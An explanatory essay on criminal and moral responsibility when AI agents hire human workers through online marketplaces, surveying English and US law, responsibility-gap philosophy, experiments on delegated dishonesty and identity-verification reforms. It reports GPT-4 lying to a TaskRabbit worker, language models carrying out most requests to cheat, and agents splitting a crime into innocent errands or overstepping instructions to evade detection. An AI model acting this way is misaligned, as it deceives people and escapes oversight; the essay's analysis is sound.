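A helper can also be guilty without knowing exactly which crime is planned. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, cites the case of a member of a terrorist organisation who guided a car full of men to an attack. He did not know whether they would use guns or a bomb, but he was guilty because he meant to help with whatever attack they had planned. Similarly, a worker who knowingly helps a client commit fraud would have a weak defence in not knowing what kind of fraud it was.

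### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

People can be prosecuted over a killing even if they say an organiser tricked them into taking part. Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, was killed in 2017. Malaysian prosecutors accused two women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, of smearing the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur's airport. According to DW's *Kim Jong Nam killing suspect freed* (2019), both said they had been paid to take part in what they thought was a prank for a reality TV show.

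Four North Korean suspects left Malaysia on the morning of the attack, so the women were the only suspects in custody. No AI was involved, but their account resembles that of a worker who finishes an errand and then finds that the client has disappeared.

Murder under Malaysian law required an intention to kill, and the women's lawyers argued that prosecutors had not proved one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Indonesian woman freed 2 years after killing* reports that in August 2018 a judge found enough evidence to infer that the women had joined the four men in a "well-planned conspiracy". The ruling meant that the trial would continue and the women would have to present a defence.

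They never had to finish it. In March 2019 prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, though DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* notes that this was not an acquittal. The evidence against Huong was stronger and included footage of her washing her hands after the alleged attack. Prosecutors refused to drop her case but later accepted a guilty plea to "causing hurt by dangerous weapons". DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019) reports a sentence of three years and four months, including time already served.

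Huong, the only person convicted over the killing, left prison in May 2019, according to the South China Morning Post. Because of the plea and the dropped charge, no court made a final ruling on whether either woman had been duped. Both claimed they had been, but they still faced a murder trial and spent about two years in custody.

It would also have been an incomplete defence, because someone who smears a liquid on a stranger's face for a prank may not intend to kill but still knows that the stranger has not agreed to be touched. The address checkers are in a better position, because what they knowingly did was lawful. The marketplace should also have a written record of what they were told, which would help to show that they were telling the truth.

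### Krook's five scenarios

Krook examines who would be guilty under mainly English law if an AI agent organised a crime. He considers five scenarios and four parties in each:

| Scenario | Deployer | AI agent | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turns to crime while pursuing a lawful goal | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The deployer asks for a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, if criminally negligent | Depends on knowledge |
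| Nobody can identify the deployer | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several people instruct the agent | Depends on intention | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Agents give orders to other agents | Depends on intention | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Of the 20 outcomes, he counts one where someone is clearly liable, ten where liability depends on facts such as knowledge, and nine where the party is not liable. He concludes from this that there is a clear responsibility gap, meaning that crimes may happen for which nobody is responsible. The table has only eight plain "no" answers, so his nine must include one of the three "unlikely" results for developers.

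The count exaggerates the gap. Five of the nine outcomes are for the AI agent itself, which could never have been guilty. It is fair to leave the agent out, just as we wouldn't count a burglar's crowbar as a suspect. That leaves four of 15 outcomes for people and companies. One of those four is for a deployer who may well be guilty but whom nobody can identify, and police have the same problem with any unsolved burglary.

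Each cell also counts equally, however rare its scenario, so the cells can't be read as probabilities. Mehta and Deshkumar's evidence suggests that most misuse comes from people rather than from agents exceeding their instructions. If so, the second row, where the deployer is guilty, describes more real crimes than the first.

A more useful test is whether a crime could happen without any guilty human. It could in the first scenario. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up a pyramid scheme, using people hired on Fiverr to register the company and organise meetings. The same could happen with a chain of agents if no deployer wanted a crime. In practice, though, the user might not stay innocent for long, because someone who discovers where the money comes from and keeps the scheme running is no longer ignorant.

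### Two changes in English law

Krook also relies on two rules that no longer apply. One is that a deployer who asks for one crime is responsible for a larger one of the same kind if they foresaw that it might happen. That rule comes from *Chan Wing-siu*, a 1985 decision that the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016).

Ameen Jogee shouted encouragement outside a house while his companion confronted a man inside and stabbed him to death. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part in the attack and realised that his companion might use the knife to cause serious harm. The Supreme Court ruled that he was guilty of murder only if he intended to assist or encourage the crime, and that foresight was only evidence of that intention. The intention can be conditional, as when burglars hope to find a house empty but are prepared to attack anyone at home.

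A deployer who asks an agent to commit fraud, knowing that it sometimes goes too far, is therefore not automatically guilty if it sends workers to burgle a house. Prosecutors face a second obstacle, because a helper's guilt normally depends on someone else having committed the crime, and neither the software nor an unwitting worker has done so. Prosecutors would have to treat the burglary as the deployer's own crime, carried out through innocent agents, and prove that the deployer intended it. The gap here is wider than Krook suggests.

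The other change narrows it. Krook writes that if a deployer gives up a plan to rob a bank, the workers who helped prepare it are immune unless they encouraged the robbery. 6KBW's *Secondary Parties Crime*, a guide from a barristers' chambers, confirms that a person who lends a burglar a torch is not guilty as an accessory if the burglar has second thoughts. But the *Serious Crime Act 2007* created separate offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which apply whether or not the crime takes place.

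Under the Act, a worker who rents a van for a client is guilty if they believe that the client will commit a robbery and that the van will help. The maximum sentence is generally the same as for the robbery. People who can prove that they acted reasonably have a defence.

The Act also covers deployers who recruit workers who do not know they are helping with a crime. Prosecutors do not have to show that the worker would have had a guilty mind, as long as the deployer would have had one if they had done the same thing themselves. Someone who advertises a parcel delivery, knowing that the parcel is a bomb, could therefore be guilty even if nobody applies. This rule is useful on a marketplace like RentAHuman, where few listings led to a hire.

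The Act's main offence still requires intention, which a court may not infer merely because the crime was foreseeable. Another provision covers people who arrange for "a person" to do the encouraging for them, but an AI agent is not a person, so prosecutors would have to argue that instructing the agent was itself an act capable of encouraging the crime. That argument is persuasive if the deployer asked for the crime, but much less so if the idea came from the agent.

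### Could the developer or the marketplace be guilty?

Section 230, which protects American marketplaces from many civil claims, does not stop federal criminal prosecutions. But Just Security explains that helping with a crime generally requires a deliberate act and a wish for the crime to succeed. It compares two cases to show how hard this is to prove against a company.

Backpage was a classified-ads website that carried ads for prostitution. Its staff removed explicit wording from ads before publishing them and coached customers on getting past its moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and juries convicted three others. By contrast, prosecutors dropped their case against the delivery company FedEx four days into the trial. They had accused FedEx of continuing to ship drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it gave those pharmacies the same service as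 everyone else.

A marketplace that merely carries harmful listings is more like FedEx, but it would look more like Backpage if its staff reworded suspicious jobs to get them past its own filters. Developers of general-purpose agents have an advantage similar to FedEx's. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse.

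A developer could also commit a crime of its own by recklessly releasing a dangerous product. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in one of its Pintos, but a jury acquitted the company. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. As in the Kim case, the person prosecuted had been physically present.

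Just Security argues that to be guilty, a developer would have to behave more like Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whom a jury convicted of murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other animals. General awareness that agents can misbehave is much weaker evidence of guilt. A developer would be at greater risk of conviction if it refused to add a safeguard that competitors already used, despite knowing that its agent kept hiring people to stalk others.

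### What is "hard AI crime"?

In *"Hard AI Crime": The Deterrence Turn* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor examine cases where software does something that would be a crime if a human did it, but no human is to blame. One of their examples is a trading program that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. They call these cases "hard" because the law can't fairly punish either the software or a person.

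They suggest a system of penalties, separate from criminal law, that would deter AI agents without blaming them. The idea comes from the economic theory of crime, in which a rational offender compares the gain with the expected punishment. An agent built to maximise profit should obey the law if:

p × S > G

Here p is the probability of detection, S is the penalty and G is the gain from the crime. If manipulating a market would earn $50,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $500,000.

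Krook doubts that anyone can punish software effectively. If regulators ban one copy of an agent, its user can start another, and banning the whole model also removes millions of copies that did nothing wrong. He compares AI agents to psychopaths, who can promise to reform without feeling guilt.

These objections are stronger against punishment as blame than against deterrence. A calculating agent doesn't need to feel guilty to be deterred, and every new copy would make the same calculation. The bigger difficulty is that many current agents don't calculate consistently. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, lost track of rules it had written itself. A more capable agent might respond to the formula by making detection less likely, and splitting a crime among strangers is a good way to do that. If the deployer had to pay the penalty, it would have a reason to supervise the agent, but then the law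 would mainly be deterring a person.

### The woman's complaint, if the firm meant it

Suppose the woman the strangers watched lives in England, and a manager at the debt-collection firm told the agent to have her watched until she was frightened enough to pay. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 makes it an offence to harass someone on at least two occasions if the offender knows, or ought to know, that it is harassment. The Act also treats what people do at someone else's instigation as the instigator's own conduct.

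The manager would probably be guilty. The software's role in writing the listings would not be a defence, nor would the workers' ignorance of the crime. Even if nobody had accepted the jobs, the manager could face a charge under the *Serious Crime Act 2007*. The instruction to the agent would be the most important evidence, and the firm or the developer may have kept a copy.

A worker who did one errand would almost certainly be innocent, because they would have had no reason to suspect a campaign. Someone who accepted the morning job every day for a week would be less clearly innocent. The test is whether a reasonable person with the same information would have recognised the conduct as harassment, and someone who records the same woman's movements every morning should at least question the purpose.

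American law could be harder to use. California's main stalking offence requires a credible threat, although a pattern of conduct can imply one. A federal stalking law covers online schemes that cause serious distress, but only if the offender intended to harass, intimidate or injure someone.

### The woman's complaint, if the firm did not mean it

In the original version, the firm asked only for address checks and nobody read the listings. Neither the manager nor the workers knew about the surveillance, and a reasonable person with the manager's information might not have guessed. Prosecutors would therefore probably have no individual to charge.

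Prosecutors could try to charge the firm itself. Krook explains that an English company generally has a guilty mind only if a director or senior manager has one. In the United States, a company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit at work for its benefit, but according to Just Security, it is unclear whether courts will extend this rule to AI agents.

The "ought to know" test gives English prosecutors a better argument. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), a former customer sued under the same Act after the company's computer system kept sending her bills and threats over money she did not owe. British Gas tried to have the case thrown out, and one of its arguments was that a computer had generated the letters. The Court of Appeal refused, noting that people program computers and enter the information. The ruling did not decide whether British Gas had harassed her, and it was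 a civil case. A criminal court might hesitate to apply it to an agent that made its own plan.

The answer could depend on whether anyone at the firm read the agent's reports. If the agent sent a record of the woman's movements and the manager read it, the manager would know what was happening, and letting the agent continue would be much harder to excuse. If nobody opened the reports, people at the firm might not learn about the surveillance until the police called.

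## Who is morally to blame?

Prosecutors may have nobody to charge over the surveillance of the woman, but the manager at the debt-collection firm probably deserves some blame for letting software hire strangers and not checking what it asked them to do. A worker who saw only a harmless errand deserves no blame. Some philosophers would excuse the manager too, because nobody can fully predict an autonomous machine. In experiments, people blame a user much less for giving an AI system a vague goal than for explicitly asking it to commit the crime.

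### The responsibility gap

When Krook writes about a responsibility gap in criminal law, he borrows an older idea from ethics. Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel in Germany, introduced it in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has roughly four steps:

1. People are morally responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can predict its behaviour.
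2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control.
3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for that behaviour.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either, so nobody is.

Ordinary cases support the first step. A driver is responsible for where a car goes, but usually not if the brakes fail without warning. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so he concluded that society would have to face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

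*Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories assign to people and the amount that strong intuitions suggest someone should bear. If lightning kills someone, there is no gap, because nobody is responsible and nobody needs to be. The surveillance of the woman is a plausible example of a gap, because a week of strangers recording her movements seems like something done to her rather than a natural event.

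The second step is less convincing for the debt-collection firm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the argument as a matter of degree: the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. But the firm could have read the listings, insisted on approving each new kind of job, or stopped the agent at any time. It did none of these things, which is the main reason it could not predict or control what the agent did.

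Having nobody to blame is only one of the four gaps in responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish. There may also be nobody who can explain to the people affected what happened, nobody who answers to the public, or nobody who feels a duty to prevent the harm. These gaps need different remedies. The woman might learn from the agent's records why strangers followed her, even if those records showed that nobody had meant it to happen.

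### Many hands and the nearest human

Many officials contribute to a government's decisions, so it is hard to say which of them is responsible for a bad one. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in 1980. Krook sees the same problem in AI agents, which act on signals from tools and other agents as well as instructions from people.

Sometimes it is hard to find out who did what, and good records can solve that. In other cases we may know what everyone did and still find that no one did enough wrong to deserve blame for the result.

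Acting in a group does not by itself reduce anyone's blame. If five people knowingly push a stranger's car off a cliff, each is to blame for destroying the car, not for a fifth of the damage. The workers who watched the woman have an excuse because they did not know about the plan, and a single worker who did not know would have the same excuse. When humans run such a scheme, whoever divides up the work usually knows what it is for, so at least one person has no excuse. In the address-check case, the software had all the reports, but possibly no person did.

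The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong people will be blamed than that no one will be. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

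A worker on an agent marketplace could easily end up in a similar position. The woman, her neighbours and the police can all see the stranger photographing her car, but none of them can see the firm. The worker also has less control than a pilot, who can at least take over the plane.

Elish's concern is compatible with Matthias's. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, angry people may direct it at whoever is in sight.

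### Is choosing the risk enough?

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology does not create a responsibility gap. In his view, people already have several ways of holding one another responsible, such as demanding reasons and criticising attitudes, and these still work when a machine is involved. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter, likewise argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily lead to a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. A victim may care more about compensation, or about making the harm stop, than about finding a culprit.

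The most useful reply to Matthias concerns risk. A deployer who cannot predict exactly what an agent will do can still know that it might do something harmful, and can deserve blame for taking that chance with other people's safety. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding its instructions at each address, independently of the others. The firm cannot know which of the 400 addresses will cause trouble, but the chance of trouble at one or more of them is:

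1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

A manager who knew this and still read nothing could hardly call the result unforeseeable. According to the reply, Matthias's first step is therefore too strict, and people need to foresee only the kind of harm, as in negligence law.

But this makes the manager responsible for carelessness and perhaps not for what happened to the woman. A second firm might run the same agent with the same lack of supervision and happen to have no trouble. Its manager would be just as careless, so if the managers are to blame only for carelessness, they deserve the same blame, and the woman's week of fear makes no difference. Many people find that hard to accept. Perhaps both managers deserve the same criticism, but only the first owes anyone an apology and amends.

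The reply also fails if the deployer was careful. A manager might choose a well-tested agent, read a sample of its listings and require approval for new kinds of job, and the agent might still find a way to have someone followed. The manager would then have made no careless choice to criticise. The risk argument makes Matthias's gap much smaller, but some cases remain.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

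Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, discussed a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would comfort the driver and tell him he was not to blame. But we would think less of him if he felt no worse about it than a bystander. He has a connection to the death that a bystander lacks, which gives him a reason to speak to the family or offer help.

A careful manager whose agent frightened someone is in a similar position. The firm started the work and hoped to profit from it, so the manager should find out what happened, stop it, explain it to the woman and offer compensation. None of this requires the manager to admit fault.

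Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens went further in a 2015 article about autonomous weapons. They proposed that a high-ranking person could agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever a weapon did, even without any other causal link to its actions. The agreement would be voluntary, so the person could not later complain that the blame was unfair.

But agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it. A person who volunteers to go to prison for a friend's burglary is still not guilty of it. A company could also abuse the proposal by paying a junior employee to be the named person for its agents, which would create a moral crumple zone by contract. The proposal works better if the person who accepts responsibility has the authority to switch the agent off, and better still if that person loses something when the agent causes harm.

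### Three people in the address-check case

The disagreements matter more for some people than for others. Compare a worker who photographed the woman's car once and suspected nothing, a worker who recorded her movements every morning and began to suspect something but never asked, and a deployer who gave the agent a vague goal:

| Idea | Worker who suspected nothing | Worker who suspected and did not ask | Deployer who gave a vague goal |
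|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias's conditions | Not responsible, because the harm was not foreseeable | Responsible for their own part, because they suspected harm and could stop | Not responsible for methods that nobody could predict |
| Many hands | Made a small contribution, with a good excuse | Made a small contribution, with a poor excuse | Started the work, so the number of workers is no excuse |
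| Moral crumple zone | Faces the greatest risk of unfair blame | May get more blame than they deserve | May get less blame than they deserve |
| Responsibility for a chosen risk | Took no unreasonable risk | Took a risk with someone else's safety | Responsible for running the agent without limits or supervision |
| Taking responsibility | Should tell the woman or the police what they know, if they learn of the plan | Should do the same, and admit to having had doubts | Should explain, apologise and compensate, even if careful |

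The worker who suspected nothing is the easiest to excuse. Marketplaces show workers very little about the purpose of a job, and we can't expect them to investigate every client who wants a photograph of a car.

A worker who suspected something was wrong is harder to judge. American courts set a demanding test for wilful blindness, but a weaker suspicion can be enough for moral blame if the possible harm is serious and the worker can easily refuse. Someone who could spare the $25 is more to blame than someone who needed it for food. Asking the agent might not have helped, since an agent can lie, as GPT-4 did when the TaskRabbit worker asked whether it was a robot. A worker with serious doubts would do better to decline the job and report it to the marketplace.

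How much blame the deployer deserves depends a lot on why the goal was vague. The firm in the original case gave a fairly specific instruction to check addresses and then neglected to supervise. A firm that told its agent to "do whatever gets these people to pay" would be more blameworthy, because harassment is an obvious way to achieve that goal. The worst deployer would be vague on purpose, hoping the agent would do something the deployer would be ashamed to request.

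### Do vague goals encourage cheating?

Experiments suggest that many people use vagueness in this way, at least when the stakes are small. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what people ask machines to do when cheating pays. The experiments had more than 8,000 participants in total, according to *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025).

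In the first main study, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a simple program by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing example data to train the program, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

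About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose training data, and 15% of those who used the dial. A second study, of 801 people, gave very similar results, although its participants could choose whether to delegate.

The 15% figure depends on how Köbis and colleagues defined honesty. The dial had seven settings, and they counted people as honest only if they chose the one at the accuracy end. Someone who left it near the middle because that seemed reasonable counted as a partial cheat. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest groups.

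In the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, Rahwan explains that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, without having to face the lie as they would if they wrote "if the die shows one, report six".

Deployers usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, however, and the effect was weaker with such instructions. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans to. Participants in a later tax experiment did want slightly more cheating from machines. They earned money, owed 35% of it to the Red Cross, and wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

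The bigger difference was in how the agents responded. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models carried out roughly 60% of such requests in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll one. All four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may behave differently. A general reminder about fairness did not stop most of the newer models tested from cheating in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's message, worked best.

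These results make vagueness a poor excuse for a deployer. They do not prove that any particular deployer was vague on purpose, since people also give short instructions because they are busy. But asking for an honest result takes almost no effort, and a deployer who profits from not asking should have to explain why they didn't.

### Whom do people blame?

People tend to excuse the person who gave the vague goal. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US to read about a theft from hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. The participants then rated how much each party caused the theft and deserved blame for it, on separate scales from 0 to 100. The average blame scores from two of the five studies, with about 160 people in each, were:

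| What happened in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to hack the bank, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The human told the AI to "generate money quickly", and it decided to hack the bank | 50 | 74 |
| The human mentioned needing money for a political campaign, and the AI decided to hack the bank for its own purposes | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the human to hack the bank, and the human did | 87 | 57 |
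| The AI told the human to "generate money quickly", and the human decided to hack the bank | 94 | 26 |

A user who gave a vague order received about as much blame as one who gave no order. That seems too lenient, at least for a user who knows that agents sometimes break rules to reach a goal. The participants may have assumed that an ordinary person would not know this. They rated the AI as better able than the user to foresee the theft.

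In the last two rows, a human is at the end of the chain, as on an agent marketplace. Participants blamed him heavily, and more than the AI that gave the order, but in both stories he knew he was hacking a bank. The scores are therefore not evidence of how people would judge someone who photographed a car without knowing why. To test Elish's idea directly, researchers would have to describe a worker who did not know about the plan and see whether people still blamed the worker.

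The ratings also depended on who else was in the story. In another study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had failed to test the AI properly. The developer's blame score was about 82. The user who gave the vague order scored about 36, compared with 50 in the version without a developer, even though he now left the AI running while he went grocery shopping.

A further study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The score of the user with the vague goal fell to 28, although he had done the same thing as before. If this pattern applies to hiring, people might blame a deployer less simply because a news report also describes a developer, a marketplace and several workers. That would be a psychological version of the many-hands problem, and a reason not to use public opinion to measure how much blame the deployer deserves.

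Carro and Lagnado write that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible when the AI had chosen the method. But Matthias's claim was about whether blame is justified, not whether people assign it. *Responsibility Gaps* even includes a strong feeling that somebody must be responsible in its definition of a gap.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports another experiment, which used real choices instead of stories. Participants could spend their own money to punish people who had behaved selfishly, some of whom had first read advice from an AI system or a human. Participants punished selfishness less if the advice had encouraged it, and more if the person had ignored advice to be generous. They considered people who followed selfish advice more responsible when it came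 from an AI system than when it came from a human, but punished both groups about equally.

This is closer to a worker's position, because a human acts last and the AI only influences the choice. It suggests that people may be slightly more lenient toward a knowing wrongdoer who says "the AI told me to", but no more than toward one who blames a human. But advice is weaker than an order from whoever controls the pay, so a worker might get more sympathy than these participants gave.

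### Do people obey an AI boss?

Whether a worker deserves blame for following a bad order depends partly on how easily they could have refused. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 people. Participants were consistently less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, including in an experiment with money at stake, partly because they saw the AI as having less of a mind.

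This is less reassuring if people simply take AI supervisors less seriously, whatever the instruction. *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) found that people also followed advice to behave morally less often when it came from an AI supervisor, because they worried less about what the supervisor would think of them. A worker told to stop if someone looked frightened might therefore be less likely to obey an AI manager than a human one.

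Physical robots seem to have less authority too. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports 63% obedience when a humanoid robot was in charge of a task and 75% when a person was. ScienceBlog's *Robot Bosses Get Less Respect and Lower Results, Study Finds*, which appears to describe the same Polish experiment, adds that people were considerably less productive under the robot.

A more recent experiment, *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), found no difference in how often people obeyed a rule chosen by ChatGPT and one chosen by a person. Each of the 977 American participants started with 20 coins worth ten cents each and lost one every second until they pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait for a sign to change before pressing the button, which took 12 seconds and so cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, but 64.3% obeyed it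 when they learned that ChatGPT had chosen it, and 63.9% did when they learned that another participant had.

Breaking that rule harmed nobody, so the experiment does not contradict Lanz and colleagues. People may accept a pointless rule from software as readily as from a human but feel freer to refuse an immoral one. The gap between obedience to humans and to software may also have narrowed as people got used to chatbots. Suri and colleagues still give a reason to doubt that workers will ignore an AI manager just because it is a machine, particularly if it can withhold their pay.

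Telling people they are dealing with AI may not make them more careful. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) found that advice promoting dishonesty made participants more dishonest whether an algorithm or a human had written it, and that disclosing the source did not change their behaviour. Workers still have good reasons to want to know who is hiring them, but a label saying "posted by an AI agent" would probably not stop many of them from going along with a dishonest job.

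In the experiments on dishonesty, people could recognise what they were being asked to do, so the human agents who refused to cheat on a die roll knew what they were refusing. An AI agent that divides a wrong into ordinary errands does not need obedient workers, because the errands give them no reason to refuse.

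## What reforms would make someone answerable?

Workers can't refuse to take part in a scheme they don't know about, so most proposed reforms put new duties on the people and companies that know or control more of it. No single reform would cover unpaid wages, injuries and crimes. Verifying who is behind each AI agent and collecting money before work starts to cover claims would help unpaid and injured workers most. To keep workers from unknowingly helping with a crime, a person or software has to review all the jobs together.

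### A verified client behind every agent

A marketplace could verify the person or company an AI agent acts for before letting the agent hire anyone. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a technical way to support this. Each running copy of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have a unique identifier linked to information such as safety certificates, past incidents and the name of the company running the system. The paper lists marketplaces for hiring people among the services that might require an ID, because an agent that can persuade people to act has much more influence on the physical world.

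IDs have to be hard to fake. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, invent one in somebody else's name, or attach a real one to a different agent. Chan and colleagues suggest existing defences, including digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

IDs could also link an agent to any agents it creates. In one of their scenarios, an agent creates several others to make scam calls, and the police follow the links back to the user who started it. If the debt-collection firm's agent had created a second agent to organise the surveillance, a similar link would have connected the two.

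This reform would mainly help people who do not know whom to sue. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone can watch an anonymous agent's every action and still have no one to sue. The unpaid address checker has this problem, because the listing never named the firm.

Marketplaces currently pay more attention to the identity of workers than to that of customers. RentAHuman's home page mentions verification for workers but not for customers. KlawWorker, another marketplace for AI agents, has three levels of verification for workers, and the highest requires government identification. Agents can set the minimum level for a job.

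Payment companies have started to check who is behind an agent. Hasmord's *Check IDs Before Checking Out* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, describes Mastercard's Agent Connect and a "Know Your Agent" framework from Visa, Mastercard and Ant. Both are meant to help shops find out who sent an agent, its budget and whether a human approved the purchase. Such tools are still immature. In June, PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) reported that ways to verify agents had not kept pace with interest in them. An agent marketplace could use these checks to find out who is paying, but it would still have to tell the worker.

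China went further in June 2026, when it released seven national standards for how agents identify themselves and work together (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). Sina's *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) describes the standards as guidance, so they do not require marketplaces to verify anyone.

He and colleagues describe a separate Chinese system, which was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. It links each agent to a verified person or company without revealing the name to other businesses. The Ministry of Public Security knows the person's identity but not which agent is theirs, while the State Information Center knows which code each agent belongs to but not whose code it is. A legal authority has to compel both agencies to combine their records to identify who is behind an agent.

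This protects customers' privacy from marketplaces, but not from a government that can compel both agencies. He and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations involved in the system, acknowledge this limit. The system would also be a poor way to recover $25, because few authorities would open a case over one errand. A marketplace that held the client's name itself could release it to any worker with a genuine unpaid claim.

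Krook objects that people can evade punishments attached to an ID by starting a new agent with a new ID. That is a good objection to punishing agents, but the new ID would still lead to the same person if the marketplace had verified that person's identity.

A paid front man is harder to deal with because, as He and colleagues warn, an ID can lead to a real person who is not the one responsible. Such people may be easy to recruit. Mehta and Deshkumar found RentAHuman listings that paid workers to open accounts for others, and some that required them to pass identity checks. Chan and colleagues warn that stolen or forged IDs could lead to false accusations, and that investigators should not rely on an ID alone.

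Some agents will never present an ID. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers, expects many to work through a customer's ordinary browser, where a website may not be able to tell them from the customer. He recommends limiting what any customer can do, with spending caps, fresh confirmation of unusual actions, and receipts. For the same reason, a marketplace would do better to verify everyone who pays for jobs than to try to identify those using agents.

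Verification also does not make an agent competent. A properly identified agent could still reject a clear photograph. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates identity, which establishes who is acting and with what authority, from evidence about reliability.

### What should workers be told?

A listing could tell workers that an AI agent is hiring them, whom it acts for and what the job is for. Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to label agents accurately, show how each job was posted, and warn workers about risky types of job. These disclosures would give workers the information they most lack, though the AI label itself may help the least. In the experiments on dishonest advice, people behaved no better when they knew that an algorithm had written it.

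The EU's AI Act already requires developers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this rule. It does not require anyone to explain the purpose of an errand, which is what a worker most needs to know to avoid helping a stalker.

Clients sometimes have good reasons to keep the purpose private. A company might want photographs of shops without alerting a competitor. The debt-collection firm has a stronger reason, because US law generally forbids debt collectors from telling outsiders about someone's debts. A worker hired for one errand might count as an outsider, and the firm's name alone could reveal the debt.

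The marketplace could record the client's name and the full purpose of the task, but show the worker a less specific description, such as "address check for a verified financial business". The worker could still distinguish a business from a private individual with an unexplained interest in someone's home. If the worker was not paid, the marketplace could then reveal the client's name.

A deployer or its agent could still lie about the purpose, as GPT-4 did when it told the TaskRabbit worker that it had an eye problem. Requiring a statement would still be useful, because a false one would help an innocent worker show that they had been deceived. The marketplace could also compare the statement with the job itself. "Address check" is a plausible reason to photograph a name by a door, but a strange reason to record when a woman leaves home every morning.

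The woman would learn nothing under these rules, because she is neither a worker nor a client. Zhu and Cai argue that people affected by an agent need their own ways to receive notice, challenge what it does and get a remedy. A simple way to do this would be to give each worker a job number to show anyone who asks. The woman could then report that number to the marketplace, even if the worker knew nothing else about the client.

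### Screening across jobs

The keyword rules that Mehta and Deshkumar tested check each listing separately, so they would miss surveillance in which one customer hires several strangers to report on the same person. A law could require marketplaces to compare jobs and identify this pattern.

Mehta and Deshkumar found patterns that are visible only when jobs are compared, including 55 groups of listings with nearly identical titles. Among programmatic posts, 41.8% of the gaps between consecutive posts were under a minute, compared with 16.7% for posts made on the web page. They also recommend limiting how quickly an account can post and requiring human approval for jobs above a certain risk.

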